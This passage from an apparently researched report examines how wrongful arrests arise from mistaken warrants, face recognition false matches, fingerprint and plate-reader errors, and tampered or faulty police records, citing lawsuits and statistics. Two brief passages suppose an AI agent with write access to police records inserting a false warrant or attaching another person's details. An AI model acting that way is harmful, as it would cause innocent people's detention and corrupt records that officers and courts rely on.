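Jose Alexander Ventura, who sued alongside Gant, had no earlier clearance to show. Police in Chino stopped him in December 2007 and found a 1994 warrant for a "Jose Ventura" who was 6 feet 1 inch tall. Ventura's driving licence listed him as 5 feet 6 inches. Chino's policy allowed an arrest on any confirmed, active warrant and gave no guidance on how closely the person had to match it. The city handed him to San Bernardino County, which held him for four days before transferring him to Los Angeles County for two more. A judge then released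 him because his fingerprints did not match. Checking whether the warrant was still active could not have helped him, because it was valid throughout.

### When the false information starts with a company

In 2019, William Woods, who was homeless in Los Angeles, told a bank that someone had run up debts in his name. Matthew Keirans, a former co-worker, had run up the debts and had been living as William Woods for about three decades. When the bank called the number on the account, Keirans answered the security questions that Woods could not. Police arrested Woods for identity theft, and he spent 428 days in jail and 147 in a mental hospital. A detective at the University of Iowa, where Keirans worked, later established Woods's identity with a DNA test of his father. Keirans pleaded guilty to federal charges in 2024.

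The bank's records, Keirans's documents and his answers all agreed because they came from Keirans, the impostor. Checking them against each other could not reveal the fraud, but the DNA test could because it did not depend on anything he had supplied.

A company can also cause an arrest by reporting a theft. Customers of the car rental firm Hertz sued after police stopped or jailed them over cars the company had reported stolen. Some said they had paid to extend their rentals, and others said Hertz had recovered a car and rented it out again without withdrawing the report. In December 2022, Hertz agreed to pay about $168 million to settle 364 claims, an average of about $460,000 each. As with a theft that a member of the public has invented, comparing the police entry with the report would not reveal the mistake, because the information needed to find it is in the company's rental system.

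### What courts offer people wrongly held

Herring asked the courts to exclude the drugs and the gun from his trial. Under the exclusionary rule, judges can bar evidence that police obtained by violating the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. In *Arizona v. Evans* (1995), the Supreme Court had refused to apply the rule to an arrest caused by a mistake in a court's database. The Court reasoned that the rule exists to restrain police, that court employees have no stake in prosecutions, and that excluding evidence would not make them noticeably more careful. It did not decide whether the rule applies when police staff make the mistake.

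In Herring's case, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four that the evidence could be used at trial, although both sides accepted that the arrest was unconstitutional. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that excluding evidence must deter enough misconduct to justify its main drawback, which is letting guilty people go free. Excluding evidence over one careless omission in another county did not meet that test. Exclusion would apply to deliberate, reckless or grossly negligent conduct, and sometimes to repeated or systemic negligence. Roberts specifically included police who "knowingly made false entries to lay the groundwork for future false arrests".

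Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg objected that negligence law assumes liability makes people more careful. A sheriff's department that risked losing evidence would have a reason to connect its database to the one in the basement, or at least to check it. She also doubted that police already had enough incentive to be careful. Anderson had looked for a warrant because he wanted to arrest Herring, who had accused him of involvement in a teenager's killing. Ginsburg added that a poor defendant would struggle to prove that a whole database was unreliable.

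Justice Stephen Breyer, also dissenting, wanted courts to exclude evidence when the police made the error but not when a court did. That rule would be easier to apply, though it would make a defendant's rights depend on which office failed to update the computer. Ginsburg's argument about incentives is stronger, since the police department, not the person arrested, controlled the database. But exclusion directly helps only people against whom police find evidence. Someone arrested without any evidence on them benefits only if the rule leads police to keep better records.

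An innocent person can sue for damages but faces two large obstacles. First, qualified immunity protects individual officials unless they violated a right so clearly established that a reasonable official would have known of it, so an officer who trusts an apparently valid warrant is usually protected. Second, a city or county is liable only if its own policy or custom caused the violation. Ventura lost his federal claim against San Bernardino County partly because its policy was to compare fingerprints when a prisoner complained of mistaken identity, even though staff had apparently not followed that policy in his case. His claim against Los Angeles County survived because a jury could have found that he had complained there.

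Courts sometimes require jailers to investigate further. The Supreme Court held in 1979 that detaining a man for three days over a New Year's weekend on a valid warrant did not violate his right to due process, but it accepted that a longer detention might if he kept protesting his innocence. A case summary from Willamette University (2016) describes a man named Garcia, who differed from the wanted person by nine inches and 40 pounds. The appeal court held that officers should have investigated, given such an obvious mismatch and his protests.

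Smith was more successful than most. The judge let his claim against Fryer proceed, reasoning that taking a stranger's birth date from a search on a common name, without further checks, could amount to recklessness. Negligence alone would not have been enough. Smith lost the first of his two lawsuits, but the litigation eventually produced $200,000 in damages and $450,000 in legal fees in *Reginald Smith v. County of Los Angeles* (Stevenson, 2022). If an AI agent wrote a false record and no official knew about it, a claimant would probably have to show that the agency had been reckless, not merely negligent, in how it used or supervised the agent.

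In April 2026, the campaign groups Rights & Security International and Privacy International published a review of 130 federal lawsuits. One of its mistaken-identity cases is that of Nathaniel Maybin, who spent more than 17 months in detention. Lawsuits can show that very long detentions happen, but not how often, because they leave out people who never found a lawyer, and qualified immunity gives lawyers a reason to decline weak claims. The number of lawsuits also differs from the number of detentions. A count of cases would include Smith twice, because he was a plaintiff in Gant's lawsuit before he brought his own, but would include Gant only once, despite his at least five arrests. As with the Los Angeles jailings, the total number of warrant arrests is missing.

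## How faces, fingerprints and number plates are mismatched

Police arrested Reginald Smith, Kelvin Gant and Jose Ventura because each shared a name or a birth date with a wanted man. A face search can lead police to someone who lives a thousand miles away and has only their looks in common with the culprit. Once a judge signs a warrant for that person, the warrant goes into the same databases as any other.

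### How a one-to-many search works

A phone that unlocks for its owner compares one face with one stored face. To identify an unknown suspect from a picture, police need a one-to-many search, which compares the picture with every entry in a database. Patrick Grother (2026) explains the steps in *Face Recognition*, a talk on the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) tests. The software finds the face in the picture and converts it into a template, a string of numbers that represents its features. It then compares this template with the stored template for each photograph in the database and gives each pair a similarity score.

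If a search uses a threshold, a minimum score that the system's owner chooses, the software returns only the candidates who reach it, which may be nobody. Investigators often search without a threshold. The software then returns a fixed number of candidates, such as the eight with the highest scores, however low those scores are. A person looks through this candidate list and decides whether any of the photographs shows the suspect.

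Face recognition algorithms do not score matches on a common scale. When two algorithms compared the same pair of photographs of John Lennon, one gave a score of 6,803.72 and the other 0.4118, and both scores indicated a strong match. Even a score that looks like a percentage is not the probability that two pictures show the same person.

Testers measure two kinds of error:

- The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people who are not in the database that still return at least one candidate at or above the threshold.
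- The false negative identification rate is the share of searches for people who are in the database that fail to return them.

A higher threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives, or misses. Misses can also harm innocent people, because if the software misses the culprit but still returns eight candidates, all eight are innocent. Misses are common for some groups. One 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI, a company that sells face searches to police, missed 15.5 per cent of women whose stored photograph had been taken ten years earlier, when they were in their early teens.

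### Searching 10 million faces

The false match rate is the chance that the software wrongly matches two different people in a single comparison. If a database holds *N* people and the suspect is not one of them, the expected number of false matches is *N* × FMR, where FMR is the false match rate. The chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − FMR)ᴺ. For a database of 10 million:

| False match rate per comparison | Expected false matches per search | Chance of at least one |
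|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 10 | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.01 | 1% |

Apple claims a false match rate of about one in a million for its phone lock. That rate is excellent for a phone, which makes one comparison, but it gives about ten false matches across 10 million comparisons.

Small databases can also produce false matches if they are searched often enough. Grother imagines a casino that compares 10,000 visitors a day with photographs of 500 known cheats. At a false match rate of one in a million, the casino would get about five false alarms a day.

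The formula assumes that any two different people are equally likely to match, but twins and siblings are more likely to. Some algorithms also keep the false positive rate roughly constant as the database grows. The table therefore shows why database size matters but cannot be used to predict how a particular product will perform.

### When the culprit is not in the database

If the culprit is not in the database and the software returns a fixed number of candidates, the top candidate is always wrong. Suppose police run 100 searches with this software and the culprit is in the database for 60 of them. Even a perfect algorithm would put an innocent person at the top of the other 40 lists. A low match score may be a sign that the top candidate is wrong, but a poor picture of the right person can also score low.

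A threshold helps only if the investigator accepts an empty result. In Grother's illustration of a Clearview search, a threshold of 45 returns nobody, but the investigator can lower it to 42 and get two leads.

The person reviewing the list is supposed to reject the wrong candidates, but this is hard because the software has picked the most similar faces out of millions. In a 2015 experiment by David White and colleagues, passport officers and students were both wrong about half the time at this task. Specialist examiners were wrong about 30 per cent of the time.

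Police may then put the candidate's photograph in a line-up for a witness. The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach* (2026), a complaint in a lawsuit over one such arrest, explains why this can repeat the software's mistake. The software chose the candidate for resembling the culprit, but police choose the other photographs, known as fillers, for resembling the candidate. The fillers therefore usually look less like the culprit than the candidate does, so a witness who remembers the culprit's face well may pick the innocent candidate.

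A line-up is more useful when police suspect someone for a reason other than appearance, such as using a stolen bank card. An innocent suspect would then resemble the culprit only by chance, and a witness guessing among six photographs would pick that suspect about one time in six. After a face search, the suspect is in the line-up because they resemble the culprit, so the resemblance cannot count as separate evidence.

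### What the NIST tests measure

The best software is now extremely good at finding people who are in the database. Grother added a 2004 portrait of himself to a gallery of 12 million other people and searched it with ten algorithms. A picture of him in full profile was among those that returned him as the first result with a high score. He concludes that a face search will succeed every time if the algorithm is recent and among the best, the person is in the database, the stored photograph is not too old, and the search picture is unaltered and reasonably clear.

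The rankings are still changing. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a large supplier of police systems, announced in August that NIST had ranked it first in most test scenarios, including a search of 12 million mugshots. It also reported over 40 per cent fewer errors than its 2025 entry had made in a test matching border photographs with visa photographs.

Police pictures are often much worse than those in these tests. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) warned that its low error rates came from mostly excellent mugshots, taken of cooperative subjects with an attendant present. Face recognition works best when the head is turned or tilted by no more than about five degrees, but shop cameras often film people from above and to one side.

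A poor picture can make software miss the right person, and it can also produce a convincing match to the wrong one. Grother shows that software can give two different people a high score when a face is only 32 pixels by 24, and that false matches also increase as the head turns away from the camera.

False matches are also more common for some groups. NIST reported in 2019 that most algorithms had higher false match rates for women, for East Asian and African people, and for the old and the very young. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* notes that these differences occur even with good photographs, for instance when a group is under-represented in the pictures used to train the algorithm.

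Grother reports how often a 2023 algorithm from the company Innovatrics wrongly matched two strangers of the same sex, age group and country of birth. It did so for about 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35, 1 in 200 pairs of Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65. In a separate one-to-many test, an algorithm returned false positives in about 1 in 16 searches for East Asian women and about 1 in 1,300 searches for East European men.

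The effect also depends on who is in the database. Grother gives the example of a database with 20,000 people from one group, whose false match rate is 1 in 100,000, and 80,000 from another, whose rate is 1 in 10 million. A thousand searches for people from each group would produce about 200 false matches in the smaller group and eight in the larger. If police hold a disproportionate number of mugshots of the group with the higher rate, the gap widens.

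The best face recognition algorithms now show very small differences between demographic groups, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*, but this helps only where police use one of them. Grother lists old algorithms as a risk and advises agencies to replace them regularly.

### Counting the wrongful arrests

In April 2026, Yu and Wessler, two lawyers at the ACLU, listed 14 people whom US police had wrongfully arrested after relying on a false face match. Most were Black. The list contains only publicly known cases, so it leaves out anyone who never learned that police had used a face search or who told nobody about it.

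Some cases took years to become public. Police in St Louis arrested Christopher Gatlin in August 2021, but his case was not reported until January 2025. Kimberlee Williams was arrested in June 2021, and her case became public in April 2026. *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests* (Wessler, 2024) put the ACLU's count of wrongful arrests at seven or more. That count has since doubled, but because of these delays, the number of arrests has not necessarily doubled.

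By June 2026, the ACLU of Florida had counted 15 cases. The added case was apparently that of Jalil Richardson of Charlotte, North Carolina, whom the sheriff's office in Jacksonville, Florida, had arrested over a car theft. He spent nearly three months in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges in May. In a sixteenth case, police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 for cheque fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he had not been at the bank.

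The known cases, involving sixteen people, do not give an error rate because nobody has published how many searches lead to an arrest. The total number of searches is far larger, with Florida's shared police system alone handling more than 8,000 a month, but most searches do not lead to an arrest.

### Four arrests

**Robert Williams.** In 2018, a thief stole watches from a shop in Detroit. The Michigan State Police used software to search for a face from the shop's video, and an old driving licence photograph of Williams came ninth on the candidate list. Detroit police put the photograph in a line-up for a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video. She picked Williams, but her identification relied on the same footage as the software's search.

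Police arrested Williams in front of his family in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours. After his night in custody, they showed him two pictures from the shop, and he said he was not the man in them (Jones, 2026, *The Face of Criminality*). Prosecutors dropped the case, and Detroit settled his lawsuit in 2024.

**Kimberlee Williams.** Someone impersonated bank customers in Maryland in December 2019 and January 2020 and withdrew thousands of dollars. A bank investigator emailed the suspect's picture to a list of police and private investigators. A recipient ran a face search and replied with the name of Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma who had never been to Maryland.

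The bank investigator told police in Montgomery County that the woman's name came from face recognition, but not who had run the search or how. Police in two other counties heard only that she had been "recognized" and was a suspect in the Montgomery case, so a guess by unknown software looked to them like a finding by another police force. Yu and Wessler write that detectives compared the photographs themselves but never checked whether she could have been in Maryland. Her social media posts placed her in Oklahoma, and nobody followed up the name on a fraudulent cheque.

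Williams was helping her daughter deliver food to a military base in June 2021 when a routine identity check at the gate brought up the Maryland warrants. She spent six months in jail in two states before prosecutors dropped the last charges.

In 2025, a woman used a fake identity card at several banks around Fargo, North Dakota. An investigator in neighbouring West Fargo ran a face search on the card's photograph, and the search returned a social media picture of Angela Lipps, who lived in Tennessee. According to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026), Lipps claims that her build, facial features and tattoos differed from those of the woman on the banks' cameras. A Fargo detective nevertheless obtained a warrant.

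US marshals arrested her on 14 July 2025. *Woman files $10 million lawsuit against City of Fargo and Police detective* (Coen, 2026) gives the police department's timeline. North Dakota booked her into jail on 30 October, but the police chief said his department did not learn she was in custody until 5 December. A week later, her lawyer told prosecutors about evidence that might clear her, including bank records that placed her in Tennessee. She was free by Christmas Eve.

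She had spent a little over five months in jail, which news reports usually round up to six. The false match explains only part of that time, because Tennessee also held her over alleged probation violations in an unrelated case. She lost her home and her car. Fargo has asked a judge to dismiss her $10 million lawsuit, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident's $10 million suit* (2026).

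**Robert Dillon.** In November 2023, a man at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, tried to persuade a girl under 12 to leave with him. According to Dillon's complaint, an officer photographed the security footage on a computer screen, producing a picture in which the man's face was blurred, shadowed and at an angle. A sheriff's sergeant apparently ran this picture through a state system of over 38 million images. He reported a "93% match" for Dillon, a crab fisherman who lived more than 300 miles away.

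The investigating officer, Scott O'Connell, phoned Dillon, who said that he had never been to the town and that he had a scar from his hairline to his nose. O'Connell then arranged a line-up for the restaurant's manager. She had not seen most of the incident but knew the man as a regular customer, and she said she was completely sure it was Dillon. Nobody showed the photographs to the girl.

O'Connell also asked for a search of number plate records, which showed that cameras had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles in the county on the day of the crime or the day before or after. This was the only check that did not depend on his face, though it did not prove his innocence, since he could have travelled some other way. O'Connell allegedly left the result out of the warrant application, along with the phone call, the distance and the manager's remark about a regular customer. The judge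 saw a match and a line-up that seemed to support each other.

Dillon spent a night in jail in August 2024 and pledged his truck to pay for his release. Prosecutors dropped the case after he sent them text messages showing that he had worked a normal day. These details are allegations, but a court can check most of them against documents.

### "Only a lead"

Police forces and suppliers reply that a match is only a lead and that officers who arrest someone on that basis have broken the rules. Many policies support this. Jacksonville Beach's policy called results "strictly investigative leads", and a model policy from the Kentucky League of Cities (2025) says that face recognition does not by itself establish probable cause. Clearview AI tells its customers its results are inadmissible in court, according to Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder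 case*.

Police should have checked the matches before making arrests. A call to an employer or a look at bank records could have cleared several of these people. After police in Reno, Nevada, arrested Jason Killinger in 2023, the officer testified that the facial recognition match had needed corroboration and had none, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*.

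But Jacksonville Beach already had a rule telling officers to find evidence beyond a match when police arrested Dillon, and Osorio's complaint describes a similar rule in Florence. Such policies don't say what counts as further evidence. A line-up can seem to qualify, and at least seven of the 14 people on the ACLU's list were arrested after a witness picked them out of one. Wessler argues that extra steps of this kind make an unreliable match worse.

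Fargo's former police chief, Dave Zibolski, at first defended the arrest of Lipps by pointing out that a prosecutor and a judge had both found probable cause. But both had relied on what the detective gave them. Zibolski also acknowledged "investigative errors" and said that the face recognition tool should not have been used.

Courts have begun to distinguish between a match alone and a match with a line-up. In November 2026, a federal judge let Osorio's lawsuit proceed, ruling that police may not arrest someone on an uncorroborated match, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025) reports that Porcha Woodruff lost her case against the officer who prepared her warrant. Detroit police had jailed her for about ten hours over a carjacking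 when she was eight months pregnant. The judge found the arrest troubling but held that Woodruff had not shown a lack of probable cause. Police in her case also had a line-up identification, which may explain the different outcome.

### Detroit after the settlement

Detroit had barred arrests based solely on a face match since 2019, but this did not protect Williams or Woodruff. Under the city's 2024 settlement with Williams, officers now need evidence beyond a face match and a line-up to seek an arrest warrant.

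The number of facial recognition searches by Detroit police has since fallen from 136 in 2021 to 100 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. All nine searches in 2025 were for Black men, and only one produced a lead.

The ACLU's list includes no Detroit arrest after Woodruff's in February 2023, but this is weak evidence that the rule makes each search safer. If the 2023 rate of one known wrongful arrest per 100 searches had continued, the 37 searches in the next two years would have led to about 0.4 such arrests, so it is unsurprising that the list has none. The fall in searches alone may explain the improvement. Some of the searches that police no longer run might also have identified a violent offender, and nobody has measured how often.

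### Fingerprints

Fingerprints are more reliable than faces when police have clean prints. Biometric Update's *Idemia PS hails progress of fingerprint biometrics at scale* describes a NIST test that compared prints from both index fingers against 1.6 million images. Idemia's software missed 0.03 per cent of the people it should have found and returned false positives in at most 0.1 per cent of searches. A print from a crime scene may be partial or smudged, and human examiners then have to judge the possible matches.

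The FBI's best-known mistake of this kind began with a fingerprint on a bag of detonators linked to the Madrid train bombings of March 2004. The FBI's computers returned 20 candidates, with Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, ranked fourth. Three FBI examiners and a court-appointed expert concluded that the print was his. The FBI arrested Mayfield on 6 May, although Spanish police had already told it that they disagreed with the match. It held him for two weeks, until Spain matched the print to an Algerian man. The US government later apologised and paid Mayfield $2 million.

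The Justice Department's inspector general found that the two men's prints were unusually similar, and a search of a very large database is more likely to turn up such a lookalike. The examiners had also begun to read details from Mayfield's print into the smudged one. The later examiners knew what the first had concluded, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

False fingerprint matches are rare in tests. In 2011, Bradford Ulery and colleagues gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each, including close lookalikes from a search of the FBI's database. The examiners wrongly declared a match in about 0.1 per cent of comparisons between different people's prints, and wrongly ruled one out in 7.5 per cent of comparisons between prints from the same finger. No two examiners made the same false match, which suggests that a second examiner who did not know the first one's answer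 would catch most false matches. But the examiners knew they were being tested, and they were not under the pressure of a bombing investigation.

### Number plates

A plate reader photographs passing cars, converts each plate into text and looks for that text on a list of stolen or wanted vehicles. If it misreads one character, it can flag an ordinary car as stolen.

In March 2009, a camera on a San Francisco police car read a 3 on Denise Green's plate as a 7. It was dark and the photograph was blurred, so the officers in the car could not check the reading. They radioed the number in, and a dispatcher confirmed that the plate was stolen. The stolen plate belonged to a grey GMC truck, but Green was driving a burgundy Lexus. A sergeant who heard the radio traffic pulled up behind her at a red light but did not compare her plate with the number, apparently assuming that the other officers had.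 Several officers pointed guns at Green, who was 47, and made her kneel in handcuffs. They held her for up to 20 minutes.

In *Green v. San Francisco*, an appeal court ruled in 2014 that a jury could find the stop unlawful, and the city later settled for $495,000. The database was correct, and the dispatcher accurately confirmed the record, but the plate number had been misread. Confirming a record cannot reveal that mistake unless somebody also looks at the car.

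### A correct match to a false file

Green and Mayfield were victims of wrong matches, and better cameras or software might have spared them. Such improvements would not help when the match is right but the file is false. When Kimberlee Williams reached the gate of the military base, the identity check correctly matched her to warrants in her name. The mistake was a decision that detectives had made in Maryland long before. Reginald Smith's biometric identifiers were allegedly on another man's warrant record, so better matching software would have made a wrongful arrest more likely.

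An AI agent with write access to police records could also cause a wrongful detention without changing the matching software, by attaching a false warrant or another person's details to an accurate set of fingerprints. A second scan would return the same false information. To find the error, someone would have to compare the file with the evidence or court order it was supposed to be based on.

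## Records altered by insiders, intruders and faulty software

People with access to police and court systems were misusing them long before AI agents became a concern. In most known cases, they read records they had no proper reason to see. This can seriously harm the person looked up, but it does not send other officers after the wrong person, as altering a record can. Public cases of alteration are much rarer, and several of the best-documented ones freed or hid someone rather than getting anyone arrested.

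### Officers who looked people up

Police arrested a former Costa Mesa, California, officer named Josett after he allegedly drove past a woman's home in violation of a restraining order, according to Police1. Prosecutors accused him of using the state's police network for 13 queries unrelated to his job between June and December 2023, New Santa Ana reported. The people he allegedly looked up included his mistress, someone she had dated and his wife. He also allegedly used the department's number plate readers to track his mistress and the men she was seeing. The department put him on leave in December 2023, but he allegedly used the readers to track his mistress's new boyfriend in June 2024, so his access evidently still worked. He is not accused of changing any record.

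The Washington Post's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026) counted at least 50 officers whom authorities had accused of or charged with misusing plate readers. In 26 of the cases, investigators or prosecutors said the officers were spying on wives, girlfriends, exes, exes' new partners or women they wanted to meet. Flock, the leading supplier of the cameras, replied that such officers are a small share of its 140,000 active users. 46 of the cases involved its system, about one for every 3,000 users, but that counts only officers who were caught.

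Brandy Almany, a sheriff's detective in Sumter County, Florida, is accused of using unrelated case numbers and creating false electronic records to make her personal searches look like part of real investigations. An internal audit found the irregular activity in July 2026, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Sumter County sheriff's detective fired, arrested over alleged database misuse*. Such entries could mislead an auditor, but they would not lead an officer to arrest anyone.

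### False entries that target someone

Officers can also add a plate to the list of cars that plate readers flag, often called an alert list or hot list. No judge approves the entry, and it need not be based on a warrant or a theft report.

The known case closest to a false warrant involved one of these lists. Local 10 News' *Keys deputy misused official databases to pursue woman he met* (2026) describes the allegations against Lamar Roman, a sheriff's deputy in Monroe County, Florida. On 3 February 2026, while working security on a television set, he met a woman who told him she had a boyfriend. He looked her up in police databases and put her license plate on an alert list. A camera detected her car on 19 February. Roman sped after her, nearly causing a head-on collision, and pulled her over. He allegedly told her he had hoped to find her boyfriend in the car and give him a hard time.

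Roman never logged the stop. He admitted what he had done when investigators interviewed him on 4 March, and the sheriff's office fired him and arrested him for accessing a computer without authority. The plate was hers and the camera had read it correctly, but the police had no reason to look for the car.

Officers have also put plates on alert lists by mistake. *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026), a list of plate-reader incidents kept by the Institute for Justice, a civil liberties law firm, includes three Colorado drivers whom police pulled over repeatedly for this reason between August 2025 and April 2026. The repeated stops show that letting a driver go did not remove the plate from the list.

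There seems to be no well-documented public case of an officer or clerk inventing a warrant or a stolen-car report to get someone arrested. One may well exist in a local court file or personnel record, and Chief Justice Roberts mentioned the possibility in the Herring ruling. Officers have faced charges over false tickets, though. According to WABC's *NYPD officer accused of writing fake summonses to car* (2019), New York officer Eric Matos allegedly wrote at least six false summonses between April and June 2018, most of them to a car owned by his girlfriend's ex-boyfriend. The charges were reported in August 2019, more than a year after the last alleged false summons.

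A Miami officer, Zamir Vargas Valerio, allegedly wrote his ex-girlfriend a ticket to get back in touch with her. Law&Crime reports that the scheme came to light because she was abroad at the time. If she had been at home, it would probably have been her word against a police officer's. In some places, ignoring a ticket can lead to an arrest warrant.

Someone who wants another person arrested may not need access to a database. Stephani Lawson set up a Facebook account in her ex-boyfriend's name and used it to send herself threats. Police arrested him four times, according to the Orange County District Attorney's *Woman Sentenced to One Year in Jail for Falsely Accusing Ex-Boyfriend* (2016). As with the Hertz theft reports, the false information came from outside the police.

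### A prisoner's release date

In early 2017, Konrads Voits broke into the computer network of Washtenaw County, Michigan, after tricking county employees by email and telephone. He changed the electronic record of at least one jail inmate to get that inmate released early. Government Technology's *Washtenaw County, Mich., Hacker Sentenced to 7 Years* reports that he changed the release date.

The attempt failed, and nobody left jail early. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Ann Arbor Man Pleads Guilty to Computer Intrusion Case* credits a careful review by jail employees, and the office's later announcement, *Ypsilanti Man Sentenced in Computer Intrusion Case*, also credits the county's IT staff. Voits received 87 months in prison, and the county lost at least $235,488 investigating and responding to the breach.

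The intrusion lasted from about 24 January to 10 March, according to IBTimes UK's *Man hacks prison computer network to alter inmate records*. Prosecutors' announcements do not say when he changed the record, so detection could have taken hours or weeks, but staff found the change before anyone acted on it. Jail staff usually have time to check a file before a release date, an advantage that a police officer at the roadside lacks.

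### A false death

In January 2023, Jesse Kipf of Somerset, Kentucky, used the login of a doctor living in another state to enter Hawaii's death registry. To avoid paying child support, he created a case for his own death and certified it with the doctor's digital signature. Many government databases then registered him as dead, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Pulaski County Man Sentenced for Cyber Intrusion and Aggravated Identity Theft*.

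This is the clearest known case of a fabricated record spreading. Kipf made one entry, and other agencies' systems copied it because it came from the proper registry with a doctor's signature. An official who checked a copy against the registry would have found that they matched. Prosecutors did not say in their announcement who discovered the false death or when. In August 2024, a judge sentenced Kipf to 81 months in prison.

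### Interpol notices and a judge's favour

Interpol, the international police organisation, circulates Red Notices, which are requests for police worldwide to find and arrest a wanted person. In June 2024, French and Moldovan authorities carried out 33 searches and detained four people over an alleged scheme to help fugitives escape such notices. Eurojust (2024), the EU's agency for cooperation between prosecutors, described bribes worth several million euros. The fugitives allegedly tried to obtain asylum-seeker or refugee status in Moldova or elsewhere to get their notices blocked or deleted.

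If that worked, whoever removed a notice may have acted properly on the documents they received. The deletion would be logged as authorised, even though the asylum file behind it contained a lie.

Some fugitives allegedly also paid bribes to have records improperly checked for notices about them. Britain's National Crime Agency found evidence of this during a separate investigation into a cybercrime network.

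The number of notices affected is uncertain. Interpol said the suspected fraud concerned only "a small number" of its 70,000 Red Notices, according to 24 News HD's *Moldova's Interpol chief charged with corruption*. Bloomberg (2024) reported that prosecutors suspected the group of removing the notices of 26 people, which would be about one notice in 2,700. These were allegations, and Radio Moldova's *Moldova cracks down on Interpol bribery scheme* reported that prosecutors were still seizing assets as the case continued.

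In a much smaller case in Mississippi, a county judge also spared someone an arrest. Jesse Burton had accused his former girlfriend of theft, and another judge had signed a warrant for her. Burton then changed his mind and ordered a clerk to rescind the warrant, which he had no power to do. The Associated Press (2019) reported that the state's Supreme Court reprimanded him and fined him $500. The woman herself had complained to the state's judicial commission, although Burton's order had kept her out of jail.

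### The Police National Computer deletions

A coding error in Britain affected far more records than any of these people did. Home Office staff had written new code for the Police National Computer to delete records of cases that had ended in no further action and that the police had no legal right to keep. On 9 January 2021, the system wrongly deleted the records of 112,697 people. It also deleted 26,329 records from the national DNA database and 195 full sets of fingerprints. The figures come from the Home Office's *Independent Review Summary of Lessons Learned Report* (2021), written by a panel under Lord Hogan-Howe, a former head of London's Metropolitan Police.

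Over the next 48 hours several people queried the deletions, but the Home Office wrongly gave the all-clear after the first alert. The team running the computer fully understood what had happened only on Monday 11 January, and the panel could not say when the team would have found out if staff at the fingerprint and DNA databases had not intervened. The fault was detected two days after the deletions, but it had been introduced on 23 November, 48 days before they stopped, according to an MP in the House of Commons' *Police National Computer* (2021) debate.

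Police forces did not get a list of the affected records until 7 February, and restoring everything took until the spring. The panel blamed poor testing, a manager who apparently had not reviewed the tests, and a close-knit team whose work people accepted without checking.

In March, the panel found that apparently nobody had come to harm or escaped justice. The restoration was not yet complete, and the panel asked the police to look further. In May, the Home Office (2021) still described the effect on investigations as minimal. The type and age of the records help explain this. None of the offences had led to a conviction, and 99.5 per cent of the records were more than ten years old, according to PublicTechnology's *Investigations may lack data during three-month process to restore 200,000 police records*.

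Matthew Rycroft, the Home Office's most senior official, told a committee of the UK Parliament that the same incident also left in place some data that the system should have deleted. Keeping records by mistake matters more for wrongful detention than deleting them by mistake, although the records in this case were not warrants. Such errors are also harder to spot, because a record that should have been deleted looks like any other, while a user may notice a missing record when searching for it.

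| Case | Access | What changed | Who noticed | Time to detection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washtenaw County jail, 2017 | Outsider, through deceived staff | At least one inmate's release date | Jail and IT staff | Not announced | No early release; 87 months in prison |
| Hawaii death registry, 2023 | Doctor's stolen login | One false death, copied to many databases | Not announced | Not announced | 81 months in prison |
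| Interpol notices, reported in 2024 | Officials, allegedly bribed | Allegedly 26 people's notices | In part, investigators on a separate case | Unknown | Four people detained in Moldova |
| Police National Computer, 2021 | Software fault | 112,697 people's records | Fingerprint and DNA database staff | 2 days from deletion; 48 from the fault | Records restored; no known harm |
| Monroe County alert list, 2026 | Insider | One number plate | Not announced | 29 days at most | One improper stop; deputy fired and arrested |

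### Why so few false warrants are known

The list may be short because controls work, or because some cases were never discovered. Washtenaw's jail staff caught a false release date in time, and Sumter County's auditors caught a detective who had allegedly hidden what she did. But prosecutors can announce only the cases that somebody discovered, so a list of those cases will make controls look effective even if they miss many others.

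Cases of officers improperly reading records suggest how much internal checks miss. The Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* covers dozens of cases, and internal investigations first discovered only a few of them. Most came to light because a victim reported the officer. In others, a journalist noticed odd patterns in the search logs, or victims looked up their own plates on a website that collects those logs. In Norfolk, Virginia, nobody noticed that one officer repeatedly typed "la la la la" as the reason for a search.

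Outside attention has quickly raised the number of known misuse cases. By October 2026, at least 27 police and sheriff's employees had been arrested, fired, put on leave or placed under investigation after reporting by USA TODAY, according to Money Talks News' *One of Nation's Most Prolific Flockers Sent to Prison for Misuse* (2026). One of them, Zachary Klein of Lufkin, Texas, had spent two years tracking his ex-girlfriend, her relatives and men she had dated. Evidence of this sort of misuse was often already in the logs, so the number of known cases depends partly on how hard outsiders look. There seems to be no public website where people can check who has entered a warrant in their name.

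False warrants are easier to discover than improper searches. Someone whose plate an officer has looked up may never find out, but a person arrested on a false warrant knows at once that something is wrong, and their lawyer has a reason to ask for the warrant. False releases are also harder to discover, because a fugitive whose notice has disappeared will usually keep quiet. If false warrants and false releases were equally common, more of the false warrants should have come to light. Instead, more false releases are known, which suggests that deliberately false warrants are less common.

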